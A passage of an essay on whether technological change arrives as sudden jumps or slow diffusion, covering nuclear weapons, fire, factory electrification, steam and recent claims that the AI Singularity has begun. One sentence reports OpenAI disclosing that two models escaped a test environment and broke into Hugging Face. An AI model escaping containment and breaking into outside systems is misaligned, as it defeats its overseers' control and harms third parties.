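The largest jump in the table is in the energy explosives release per kilogram. Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. This figure rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. It was about 4,500 for Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

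A fourfold rise in a thousand years is one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, or more than 5,000 years at that rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and gets about 7,000 years. It also tries a straight line and an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder, and both still give more than 3,000 years.

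Whether progress looks like a sudden jump depends on the quantity measured. By 1946, the United States had built nine nuclear bombs. In 2014 dollars, another one cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 with a share of the development costs. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough because that price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper for the same explosive power.

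The amount of destruction in a single raid didn't jump much either. On one night in March 1945, about 280 American bombers burned a large part of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. The destruction at Hiroshima was comparable, but it took only one aircraft.

AI Impacts thinks the jump from chemical explosives to nuclear bombs has a mainly physical cause: chemical explosives rearrange the electrons around atoms, while a nuclear bomb releases the far greater energy inside the nucleus. It thinks the chain reaction explains less of the difference than people often assume. Commenters on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* disagree about whether physics explains how suddenly the weapons arrived. One stresses the work of scaling up uranium and plutonium production, and another objects to fitting the bomb into a gradual pattern by choosing a convenient metric and period.

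People who describe progress as gradual and people who describe it as sudden are mostly talking about different things. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942. The Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and some 90 per cent of that went on factories and making the nuclear material. The total amount of uranium and plutonium the factories had produced rose steadily before July 1945, while the power of the strongest explosive stayed flat until it jumped that month. It jumped because a chain reaction needs a critical mass, so the engineers couldn't work up to it through bombs ten and then a hundred times as powerful as TNT.

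### How often jumps happen

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 12 (32 per cent) had at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The researchers treat that share as a loose upper limit because they had looked for trends that might contain jumps. Even in those 12 trends, such jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of total progress on average.

Sempere used a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, and judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article. He thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big (24 per cent of the sample), and guessed that about four (8 per cent) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. One person's reading of Wikipedia is not very strong evidence, and he admits that his interest in discontinuities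 may have led him to see too many. Still, the two studies together suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

Measuring jumps in years makes them much easier to find in slow fields than in fast ones. If a quantity doubles every 500 years, as explosive energy once did, a 15 per cent improvement counts as a century of progress. If it doubles every year, a century of progress means multiplying it by about 10^30. One commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American AI project costing a trillion dollars, at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. AI computing was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

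AI Impacts' two AI cases are weaker evidence for gradual progress than they look. It found that neither the ratings of chess programs nor AlexNet's error rate in image recognition jumped ten or more years ahead of trend, and the chess ratings were at most about four years ahead. But progress in both was so fast that even a dramatic improvement could hardly have put them a decade ahead, and image recognition had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison.

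Another commenter thought the graphs were beside the point, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' perspective. European ships had improved over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered the improvements all at once when the Spanish landed in 1519. A technology that develops smoothly can still be a sudden change for people who had no part in developing it.

### Radical ideas and small improvements

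Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks technological progress needs both large and small steps. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he distinguishes macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, which improve, adapt and reduce the cost of techniques already in use. Microinventions are far more common and account for most gains in productivity. But they run into diminishing returns without an occasional macroinvention, and most macroinventions are of little use until microinventions make them practical.

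This fits Grace's observation that jumps often come with a change in the rate of progress. At a quick count, 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by nearly 6 degrees a year afterwards. The new ceramics had given chemists a family of materials they could keep improving.

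A radical idea can come years before a jump in performance. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was a radical invention, but its top speed was around 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909, and it could fly only a few hundred feet. Over the next sixteen years, engineers gradually increased aeroplanes' speed and range, while ships still held the record for crossing the Atlantic. Then, in June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

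## How fire and electricity became transformative

Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919, but no airline offered a regular passenger aeroplane service across it until 1939. Until then, nearly everyone travelling from London to New York went by ship. Defenders of the incremental view think this pattern is normal. They argue that a discovery has little effect until people apply, spread and improve it, so a history centred on the discovery dates the change too early.

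The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly makes a similar argument against the idea of a singularity. Following an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with electrification, he writes that technological change moves at the pace of adoption, not innovation.

Fire and electricity are good tests of the objection because both clearly transformed human life. But there is much less evidence about fire than about electricity. Archaeologists have some burnt bones, stones and patches of ground, while decades of census figures cover the machinery in American factories.

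### Fire

People could use fire long before they could make it, by taking a burning branch from a fire started by lightning and keeping it fed. According to World Archaeology's *Earliest evidence of fire-making* (2026), people probably began using wildfires this way more than a million years ago. The best early evidence is from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, where researchers found burnt bone and plant ash about a million years old some 30 metres inside, where a wildfire was unlikely to reach. Burnt patches at open sites in Kenya are about half a million years older, but natural fires could have caused those.

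Researchers disagree by more than a million years about when humans began using fire regularly. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that the early human species *Homo erectus* was cooking about 1.8 million years ago, because its small teeth and probably small gut suited soft food. He has no hearths from that time as evidence, and slicing or pounding raw food would also have made it easier to chew. Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa reviewed the European sites in 2011 and found no convincing sign of habitual fire use before about 400,000 to 300,000 years ago, although people had been living through European winters for much longer. At Tabun Cave in Israel, burnt flints become common from about 350,000 years ago.

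Some groups may have gone without fire much later than that. Dennis Sandgathe and colleagues studied two Neanderthal caves in south-west France, with layers from roughly the past 100,000 years. They found plenty of burnt material from warm periods and very little from cold ones, when people needed fire most. This pattern makes more sense if the Neanderthals there collected fire from wildfires than if they could light it whenever they liked, because lightning is more common in warm periods.

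Until recently, the oldest direct evidence of people making fire was about 50,000 years old and came from northern France. In December 2025, a team led by the British Museum reported in *Nature* that people made fire about 400,000 years ago at Barnham in Suffolk, England. Associated Press' *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025) lists the main finds: a patch of baked clay, flint hand axes cracked by intense heat, and two fragments of iron pyrite. Pyrite gives off sparks when struck against flint, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that people brought it to the site to make fire. Zimmer (2025), in The New York Times, says that a group of Neanderthals repeatedly lit fires at the site, a watering hole, over several generations.

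The case for deliberate fire-making depends heavily on the pyrite fragments, which Davis, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, describes as only two centimetres in size. Even if the team is right, one site can't establish how common the skill was. Nobody has found equally direct evidence from the next 350,000 years. Perhaps most groups made fire and left no trace of how, or perhaps groups learned and lost the skill many times.

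Barnham also shows a problem with dating a change by its discovery. A single excavation there moved the earliest known fire-making back by 350,000 years, but it hardly changed what we know about when most people began to depend on fire. Nick Ashton, one of the archaeologists, told Zimmer that many people already "had a hunch" that humans were making fire by then.

Many of the uses of fire came much later:

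| Use | Early evidence | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Fish teeth from Israel, about 780,000 years ago | Wrangham would put cooking a million years earlier |
| Tar for fixing stone tools to handles | Italy, about 200,000 years ago | How deliberately people produced the first tar |
| Pottery vessels | Xianrendong Cave in China, about 20,000 years ago | Whether the layers around the pots had been disturbed |
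| Copper smelting | Serbia, about 5000 BC | Whether people elsewhere did it independently |
| Widespread iron-working | Eastern Mediterranean, after about 1200 BC | How much earlier people smelted iron on a small scale |

People used fire every day long before they had metal, because smelting depended on further discoveries. Copper melts at 1,085 °C, hotter than an ordinary campfire, so smelters needed charcoal, a closed furnace and some way of blowing air into it. They also had to discover that certain green or blue stones yield metal.

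A critic of the single-event view can call smelting an application of fire, but a defender can reasonably call it a new discovery. Fire is also weak evidence about how quickly its uses spread. One layer of a cave floor may cover thousands of years, so archaeologists often can't tell a practice that spread in fifty years from one that took five thousand.

### From Faraday to the factory

The history of electricity is much better documented than that of fire. In 1831, the English scientist Michael Faraday showed that moving a magnet through a coil of wire produces an electric current, which is the principle behind most generators. For the next few decades, the main practical use of electricity was the telegraph, which ran on batteries. Warren Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* dates the first motor powered by a generator to 1873 and the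 sale of electricity as a commodity to 1882, the year Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York. The first factory motors probably followed in 1883, more than half a century after Faraday's experiment.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) made the slow spread of electricity well known among economists. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, wanted to explain why productivity growth had not obviously risen even though businesses had bought so many computers. He pointed out that someone in 1900 could have been just as disappointed with the dynamo, or electric generator. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power for factory machines in 1900 and took two more decades to reach half. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, adds that only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, about twenty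 years after the invention of the light bulb.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, gives figures for American manufacturing that run up to and beyond the point where motors took over. In the last two columns, the level in 1879 is 100:

| Year | Electric share of machine power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
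| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1889 and 1919, the share of factory power supplied by electric motors rose from almost nothing to more than half, but output per hour grew by only about 1.3 per cent a year. Over the next ten years, output per hour grew by about 5.6 per cent a year. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half over the same period.

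How widely electricity had been adopted also depends on the measure. Around 1920 it was the main source of factory power, but ICEF (2024), a paper for the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, puts its share of all the energy Americans used at 1 per cent in 1920, 3 per cent in 1950 and about 15.5 per cent in 2020.

### One motor, several motors, a motor for each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room, and if the engine broke, work could stop in the whole factory. Devine found estimates that turning the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

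At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Mills could now use power from a distant river, and small workshops could replace small steam engines, which wasted a lot of coal. But people inside the factory worked much as before.

From the 1890s, more owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a much shorter shaft. The General Electric works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning a total of about a mile of shafting. Managers could switch off a department that had no work, or run one at night without turning the shafts in the others. They could also put a workshop in a separate wing, which would have been awkward to reach with belts from a central shaft.

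Group drive typically reduced coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a factory's products, so even in the best case this lowered the total cost by less than 1 per cent.

The main gains came when engineers removed the shafts and gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order of the work, so parts no longer travelled back and forth across the factory. Removing the belts also made room overhead for cranes and better lighting. Belts had slipped under heavy loads, slowing the machines, whereas individual motors held a steadier speed. A fault now stopped one machine instead of a department, and a firm could add a room without rehanging shafts.

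In 1901, Professor Francis Crocker of Columbia University told a technical meeting that factories often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from electric driving, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify and were willing to talk about it, so they may overstate the typical gain. But even a smaller gain would have mattered much more than the savings on coal. Suppose a factory spends half its money on materials and half on workers, machines and buildings. If it makes 25 per cent more without spending more on the second half, the cost of workers, machines and buildings per article falls by a fifth, and the total cost per article falls by 10 per cent.

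Salesmen won early customers for electric drive by promising lower coal bills, and the customers discovered the larger benefits afterwards. The head of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

### Why the gains took so long

Engineers were discussing unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, in the 1890s. By 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to use it, but it became standard only in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to existing factories, which owners could not profitably replace while they still worked.

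Suppose an old factory makes an article for 80 cents in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric factory could make it for 70 cents, but would need another 20 cents per article to pay off the building and machines. The owner of the old factory should keep using it, because he has already paid for the building and 80 cents is less than 90. A new firm would have to pay the extra 20 cents for a building of the old type too, so it would choose the electric design at 90 cents over the old one at 100. The better technology therefore spreads mainly as firms expand and old factories wear out. A former employee of a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that it had turned its line shafts with electric motors until 1962.

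Unit drive was also expensive. Machines that shared a motor rarely all needed full power at once, so the motor only had to handle their average load plus a margin. Separate motors each had to handle their own machine's peak load, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times as great.

The machines also needed redesigning. Toolmakers had built them for belts and pulleys, and in 1901 attaching a motor often brought little improvement. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 per cent of their products for unit drive, but one engineer complained that tools needed "a complete re-design" for use with motors alone. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

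Cheap power depended on another set of inventions and businesses. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, which wasn't possible for small firms that couldn't afford a generator. Steam turbines and alternating current then allowed large power stations to serve whole regions, and by 1919 power companies supplied the electricity for 57 per cent of the capacity. Some of these companies also taught people how to use electricity. In 1905, Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

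### Doubts about electricity's role

David and Wright don't think electricity alone caused the surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. The new factories also suited people who could read instructions and learn a series of routines, and American high schools were producing many more such people.

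Part of their evidence that electricity mattered is that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. They compare this broad surge to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, rather than to mushrooms, which spring up in scattered places for unrelated reasons. They also found that industries that electrified more gained more output from their capital.

Britain had a similar but smaller acceleration. Factory productivity, measured against labour and capital together, grew by 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War and 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but their productivity never grew as fast as it had in America in the 1920s. Either electricity needed other factors to produce a surge, or those factors caused much of the surge themselves.

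Later comparisons with more countries gave weaker support to the idea that electricity caused a surge in productivity. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) found that output per worker accelerated as electricity spread in the United States, Britain and Japan, but not in Germany. It also dated most of the lasting American acceleration to between 1906 and 1924, and suggested that part of the growth in the 1920s came from the business cycle. This makes the surge less abrupt than it looks in figures taken every ten years. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) added France to the comparison and concluded that electrical power had not produced a general productivity boost.

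Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer challenged the yeast comparison in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2019). They built new productivity estimates for the American economy from 1899 to 1941 and found growth in many sectors, but attributed it to many innovations rather than one dominant technology such as electricity.

These studies weaken the claim that one technology transformed the economy after a long delay. They give little support to the single-event view, because many separate sources of growth are even harder to date than one. David's explanation of the changes inside factories remains convincing, since engineers described them at the time, but it is uncertain how much of the national increase in productivity those changes account for.

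### Steam

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Crafts estimated how much steam power, including railways and steamships, added to the yearly growth of British output per worker. It added about 0.01 percentage points between 1760 and 1800, 0.02 between 1800 and 1830, and 0.2 between 1830 and 1850. The contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt patented his improved engine.

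At those rates, steam raised output per worker by less than half a per cent over the last forty years of the eighteenth century, and by more than 8 per cent over the twenty years after 1850. British water wheels supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines in 1800, and the two supplied about the same amount in 1830.

Steam, by contrast, was slow because the engine itself had to improve. According to Devine, manufacturers who changed from water to steam did not have to rearrange their factories in any major way, because the engine turned the same kind of shafts as the water wheel. But early engines burned so much coal that they made sense mainly where coal was very cheap, such as at a coal mine. High-pressure engines later produced far more work from each ton, which made steam economical in many more factories and ships.

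Even at its peak, steam added less than half a percentage point a year to growth. Crafts thought this was modest compared with the later effect of computers.

### Complementary innovation and the J-curve

Electric motors needed new machine tools, new buildings, cheap power and people who knew how to combine them. These are complementary innovations, meaning that each makes the others more valuable. A reliable electricity supply makes a single-storey factory a better investment, and the return on a power station rises as more factories use electricity. While one part is missing, the others may earn too little for anyone to invest in them. Once it arrives, several can spread together, so gradual preparation can lead to a fairly quick change.

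Even now that electricity is an old technology, its benefits can take time to arrive. The International Growth Centre describes a study of rural South Africa, where households received free connections and some free electricity. The economic benefits still came slowly, because families needed appliances to use the electricity and often needed credit to buy them.

Statistics can exaggerate the delay, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend a lot of time on training and reorganisation, which national accounts mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity at first and later rises faster than it, tracing a J shape on a chart.

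Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week. For a year, the owner takes ten of them off production to plan a new layout and learn how to run it. Output falls to 900 chairs a week, and since statisticians count chairs but not plans, productivity seems to have dropped by 10 per cent. The ten then go back to making chairs, and the new layout lets everyone work 20 per cent faster, so output rises to 1,200. Measured productivity has risen by a third in one year, although the real improvement is 20 per cent.

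Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. But better accounting would not have made the benefits arrive sooner, just as customers in the example would still get only 900 chairs a week for a year.

### An example of diffusion

The spread of a new technology or practice often follows an S-curve. A few people try it, others copy them, and the pace falls when few are left to persuade. Even practices that involve no machinery can spread this way. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, starts with the Cistercians, a medieval order of monks that founded about 80 per cent of its eventual total of about 740 monasteries in its first hundred years.

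To see what this does to growth, suppose a technology raises the output of every firm that adopts it by 50 per cent, immediately and permanently. Adoption rises from 5 per cent of the economy to 80 per cent in 30 years, along the logistic curve

s(t) = 1 / (1 + 19e^(−0.144t)),

where s is the share of the economy that has adopted the technology and t is the number of years. If output without the technology is always 100, total output is 100 + 50s:

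| Year | Adoption | Total output | Gain per year at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 102.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 18% | 109.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 49% | 124.3 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 80% | 140.0 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 94% | 147.2 | 0.4 |

The yearly gain starts at about 0.3 per cent of initial output and peaks at about 1.8 per cent just after year 20, when half the economy has adopted the technology, even though the technology itself hasn't improved. An economist who measured growth only in the first few years would conclude that the technology was a disappointment, and one who measured it around year 20 might look for a recent breakthrough. Change is fastest at a single moment, but that moment doesn't stand out much because the gain stays above half its peak for about 24 years.

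The example closely resembles factory electrification, in which the electric share of machine power rose from 5 per cent in 1899 to 78 per cent in 1929. But the example's curve gives almost equal gains in the second and third decades, about 15 or 16 units each, while output per hour in American factories grew by about 1.1 per cent a year in the second decade and 5.6 per cent in the third. So the spread of motors alone can't explain the surge of the 1920s. The difference could come from the switch to unit drive, which made each motor more useful, or from more expensive labour, better schooling and other innovations of the time.

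### Histories of use

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton argues that most histories of technology wrongly concentrate on inventions. He thinks historians should study the things people used, including old ones, and that this gives a very different picture of any period. For example, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses because its army didn't have enough trucks, but histories that concentrate on inventions usually present the Second World War as the war of radar, rockets and the atomic bomb.

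Edgerton also argues that a technology's importance depends on what people would have done without it. The economic historian Robert Fogel had made this kind of comparison for American railways in 1964, estimating that without them the country's output in 1890 would have been less than 5 per cent lower, since canals and wagons could have carried much of the freight. Other economists have disputed the figure, but the comparison is a useful check on claims that one invention made the modern world.

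A history of how people use a technology can also include its harms, which often depend on how widely it is used. io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* calls penicillin and the dynamo "Singularity-level" technologies that solved serious problems and then created others nobody had imagined, such as resistant bacteria. Resistance does become a public danger mainly through mass use. But Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, so this problem was easier to foresee than the article suggests.

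Counting use can mislead too. Only two atomic bombs have been dropped in war, yet every government with a serious enemy has had to think about them since. Use can also be rare because a technology works so well, as when a vaccine makes a disease disappear. And somebody had to invent the motor before anyone could use it. In the diffusion example, total output would have stayed at 100 without the discovery. The incremental view is right that most of the gain comes decades later, but the whole gain still depends on the discovery.

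### Limits of the comparison

Electricity and steam are famous among economists partly because their effects took a long time to arrive, but discoveries can be applied very quickly when the complementary innovations already exist. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and within weeks doctors were using them to look at broken bones. Many physics laboratories already had the necessary tubes, coils and photographic plates, and doctors didn't need to rebuild their hospitals to use X-rays.

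Countries that copy a finished system can also move faster than the country that developed it. David and Wright think this is why electricity spread so quickly through British factories after the First World War. They add that Japan had a much shorter age of steam than America or Britain because electric power arrived while its factories were still developing. They warn against using how the dynamo spread to predict how the computer will, since the outcome depends on decisions people have yet to make.

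Newer technologies have reached countries much sooner after their invention than older ones did. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. The average was more than a century for steam and motor ships, about fifty years for electricity, and roughly fifteen for personal computers and mobile phones. These figures measure only when a technology first arrives in a country. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

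Faster adoption could make a gradual process look like a single event. If adoption in the diffusion example took three years instead of thirty, the yearly gain would peak at about 18 per cent of initial output, roughly two years after the start. People living through the change would probably call it a sudden break, even though the mechanism would be the same.

Electricity spread slowly partly because power stations took time to build and old factories took time to wear out, and partly because people needed time to have ideas and learn new methods. People had to work out how to smelt copper with fire, redesign lathes for electric motors and train the operators, because the technologies themselves couldn't do that work. Engineers had been recommending unit drive since the 1890s, but they and their customers took about thirty years to design the tools, rearrange the factories and persuade one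 another that it was worth the money.

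## The Singularity redefined as a period

Someone who accepts that electric motors took decades to change factories can still believe in the Singularity by saying that it will also take years or decades. Several writers have described it this way, and since 2025 so have some people who run AI companies.

### Kurzweil's period and Brooks's

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life can't go back to what it was. In his account, growth rates stay finite but get so high that history seems to break, at least to people who haven't enhanced their minds. Someone who had merged with machines would presumably keep up and see no break.

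This definition fits poorly with his date of 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts that AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. The same passage calls the merger an event. Both descriptions can be right if 2045 is a milestone in a longer process. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings, so one would occur about every six months between 2029 and 2045, and none would stand out to the people living through them.

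Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that the singularity would be a period and not an event. He expected people to invent, improve and sell ever more capable systems in fits and starts, for ordinary economic and social reasons, and eventually to build machines with minds recognisably like ours.

Kurzweil describes a period in which progress keeps accelerating because each technology helps to build the next. The systems in Brooks's forecast improve as cars do, when somebody will pay for a better one. Without the word "singularity", his forecast would be a plain statement of the incremental view.

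### A Singularity in the past

If the Singularity can be a period, it may already have happened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued this in a 2010 blog post, which the economic historian DeLong (2013) quotes in full in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. Shalizi thinks the Singularity was what we call the industrial revolution, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". He finds all the usual signs in that period: technology grew exponentially, even geniuses couldn't extrapolate it far ahead, the change disoriented everyone, and old limits of distance and time disappeared. In place of superhuman machines, he points to markets and bureaucracies, vast systems that process information and keep expanding, though he admits they aren't intelligent in the way people are.

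DeLong agrees, and adds that before about 1800 the economy changed so slowly that a historian of a single century could treat it as an unchanging background. But he thinks the transformation is only half finished. In 2013, by his figures, a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with average incomes above $20,000 a year.

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson made the same claim, using his mother's life as an example. She was born in a small Kentucky town, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city, and two weeks before she died, her daughter phoned her from Thailand. Bisson thinks the curve has since levelled off into an S and that everything newer is a refinement. He sees the iPod as already implicit in the wind-up gramophone. He says it all happened "in an instant of historical time", but his curve starts 500 years ago with the printing press.

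The flattening is a fair description of passenger aircraft, which fly about as fast now as they did in the 1960s, but a poor description of computing. Bisson also wrote that computers would never tell us anything we hadn't told them to. That claim is hard to reconcile with the report in Shivam's *AI singularity explained* that, in July 2026, a model from the AI company Anthropic helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old open problem in mathematics.

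A writer for The New Atlantis replied to Shalizi that a Singularity can't be the one its worshippers hope for if it can happen without our noticing, or if we can still debate whether it happened. This is a good objection to the religious hope, but people can live through an enormous change without having a name for it. "Industrial revolution" became a common term in English only in the 1880s, about a century after the revolution began.

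A reader's comment under the same reply raises a better objection by quoting Vinge's remark that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. Shalizi's list fits the nineteenth century because he puts systems that aren't minds where Vinge puts superhuman intelligence. Still, if the rest of his list is right, rapid change, general disorientation and failed forecasts can all occur without a superhuman mind, so they can't show that a machine-driven Singularity has begun.

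### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Heads of AI companies have put the period in the present:

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | "2026 is the year of Singularity" |
| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" |
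| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| 17 October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" |

Musk's posts are a few words long and don't define the Singularity. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* reports that in January he also said we had already entered it. His July post was a reply to someone else's post about recent AI advances.

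Hassabis's metaphor is ambiguous, because foothills can be the lowest part of a mountain range or the land in front of it. Shivam reports that Hassabis described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal, which puts the Singularity in the future. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes him as suggesting that we're already in its early stages.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argues that the least likely part of the work is over, because researchers have already had the insights behind systems like GPT-4. Those systems now help researchers build better ones. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but notes that it isn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code unaided. He also describes two other feedback loops, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres and robots may eventually build other robots. He argues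 that people get used to each new wonder and start asking for the next, so "the singularity happens bit by bit". Fortune (2025) placed him in the slow, "or at least, slowish", takeoff camp.

The essay's references to an event horizon and a takeoff imply a boundary and a start, which contradicts Altman's description of progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. No date on such a curve is special, so it gives no reason to put the horizon before June 2025 rather than after it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that feeling you are at a critical point is no evidence that you are at one, which is similar to Kelly's argument about steep charts.

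Altman could answer that the loops will make progress accelerate. He writes that the rate of progress would be "quite different" if researchers could do a decade's work in a year. That change would make his gentle version a Singularity, but he describes it only as a possibility.

Altman's remark, made on the Relentless podcast in July 2026, came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he added, "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) takes him to mean that AI can now improve itself, but in the words it quotes, he said that he and his colleagues had reached the moment they used to talk about over lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be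 wonderful for the world.

### Clark's lecture

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke to economists and bankers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok. Unlike Musk, he defines the singularity. In a text published two days later in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes it as a future in which AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress as a whole, so that people struggle to keep up. He believes 2026 brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

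As evidence, he notes that AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, that researchers have used AI to design viruses and find drug candidates, and that AI can increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely. He adds that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

But none of this shows that science as a whole has sped up, which is how Clark defines the singularity. He describes the achievements as "the first signs" that AI may be able to do frontier science, and he expects the speed-up in "the coming years". So he has evidence that machines can do some research, and he predicts that this will raise the overall pace. He may well be right, but it would be clearer to say that he expects the singularity than that it is here.

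According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, Clark also described an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which American output rises from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 9 per cent a year, which would double output about every eight years, though real growth would be slower if the figures include inflation. Such growth would astonish most economists. Yet in his debate with Vinge, Hanson had suggested a doubling every two years, and he wasn't sure that even this was fast enough to count as a singularity.

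### What the critics deny

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's remark, and Shivam reports their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he didn't believe AI had reached the threshold and didn't think Altman believed it either. A month earlier, Altman had given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. This objection is good if "in the singularity" means that machines are already designing their successors, but weaker against the gentle version, in which the machines' share of the work starts small and grows.

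Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". He had told Popular Science that in the Singularity, machines take over science and engineering, and progress becomes too quick to follow. He also said that experts in AI research already can't keep track of the state of the art. By his account, then, people can lose track of a field before machines take it over. For generations, doctors have been unable to read every new medical paper, so the takeover has to be the decisive part of his definition.

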